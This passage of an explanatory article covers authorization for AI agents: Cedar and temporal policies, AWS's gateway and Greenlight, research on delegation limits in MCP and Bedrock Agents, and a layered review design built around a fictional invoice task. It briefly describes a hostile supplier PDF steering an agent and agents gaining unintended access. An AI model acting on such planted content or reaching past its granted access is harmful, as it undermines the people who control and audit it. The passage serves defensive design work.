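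AWS writes the rules in Cedar, a language without loops or stored state, so they can be analysed mathematically. The analysis can show that a change permits more than the old rule did, even when it looks stricter. For example, if the discount rule excludes limited editions and someone adds a condition limiting that exclusion to orders above 200 items, an order for 73 limited editions now gets the discount.

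Without stored state, a Cedar rule can't depend on what the agent did earlier. For example, it can't forbid outside email after the agent has read a supplier's PDF. AWS's *Temporal policies* adds a second language, Dogwood, for rules about a session's history. InfoQ (2026) reports that checks can take longer as the history grows, that a rule that works for calls in sequence can fail when calls run at the same time, and that Cedar's mathematical analysis no longer applies. A company therefore has to choose between rules that use history and rules it can fully analyse.

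The AWS gateway mainly checks attributes, including a call's arguments and the time. A company can add roles by including them in the login token. AWS's examples don't follow links between records, and the gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that in December AWS also previewed Greenlight, a service that looks for combinations of access that would let an agent do something unintended.

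Surapani and colleagues assessed two other arrangements that companies can deploy today, MCP with OAuth and Amazon's Bedrock Agents. Neither can narrow authority when one agent passes work to another. In Bedrock Agents, the second agent runs with permissions attached to a role rather than a subset of the permissions the user delegated. The researchers consider the strongest available option to be a combination of MCP's requests for additional scopes, a cloud platform's identities and logs, and a separate enforcement point that checks arguments and history.

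### When a role is enough

Many agents need much less. For a single agent in one organisation, with a fixed set of tools and no sub-agents, Surapani and colleagues consider a verified identity and a check on every call essential. Records for auditors are also important, but explicit delegation and task-based expiry can wait until the system grows.

Microsoft's guide to an invoice review agent shows how much a simple design can achieve. The guide starts with a written list of what the agent may do, and treats a requirement as unenforceable until someone turns it into a role assignment, a tool definition or a runtime check. The agent gets a tool that fetches one invoice instead of a general tool for running database commands. With a tool this narrow, the policy can be less detailed, because the agent has no way to express a dangerous request.

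If Dana only wanted the agent to check that each March invoice has a purchase order number, a role with this one tool would be enough. The steps are known, the agent can't change or send anything, and a hostile PDF could at most cause a wrong answer. AWS likewise considers fixed workflows useful for well-understood tasks but too rigid for agents that must adapt.

More layers become worthwhile as the task changes:

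| Feature of the task | What to add |
|---|---|
| Different users may see different records | A relationship or attribute check |
| The agent may discover needs that nobody listed | Short grants |
| The agent changes records or sends information outside | A check at the moment of effect |
| Several agents share the work | A shared record of limits |

Dana's full task has the first three features, and has the fourth too if the agent delegates. Even then, only some calls need a person's attention. Surapani and colleagues suggest that low-risk reads proceed with a narrow token and a log entry, that the service check medium-risk actions, and that the system ask a person again before payments, deletions, permission changes or outside messages.

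The automatic checks run quickly, so most of the time goes into writing the rules, correcting wrongful refusals and waiting for people. Suppose each price mismatch leads to two access requests, and the legal reviewer spends two minutes on each. With 100 mismatches a month, that is nearly seven hours of review. If almost all the requests are routine, the legal department could approve access in advance to the contract and price schedule of any supplier whose mismatch a separate program has confirmed, and have the reviewer handle only the other requests. A company with three mismatches a month would spend only 12 minutes on reviews, so it might never save as much time as it spent writing and testing that rule.
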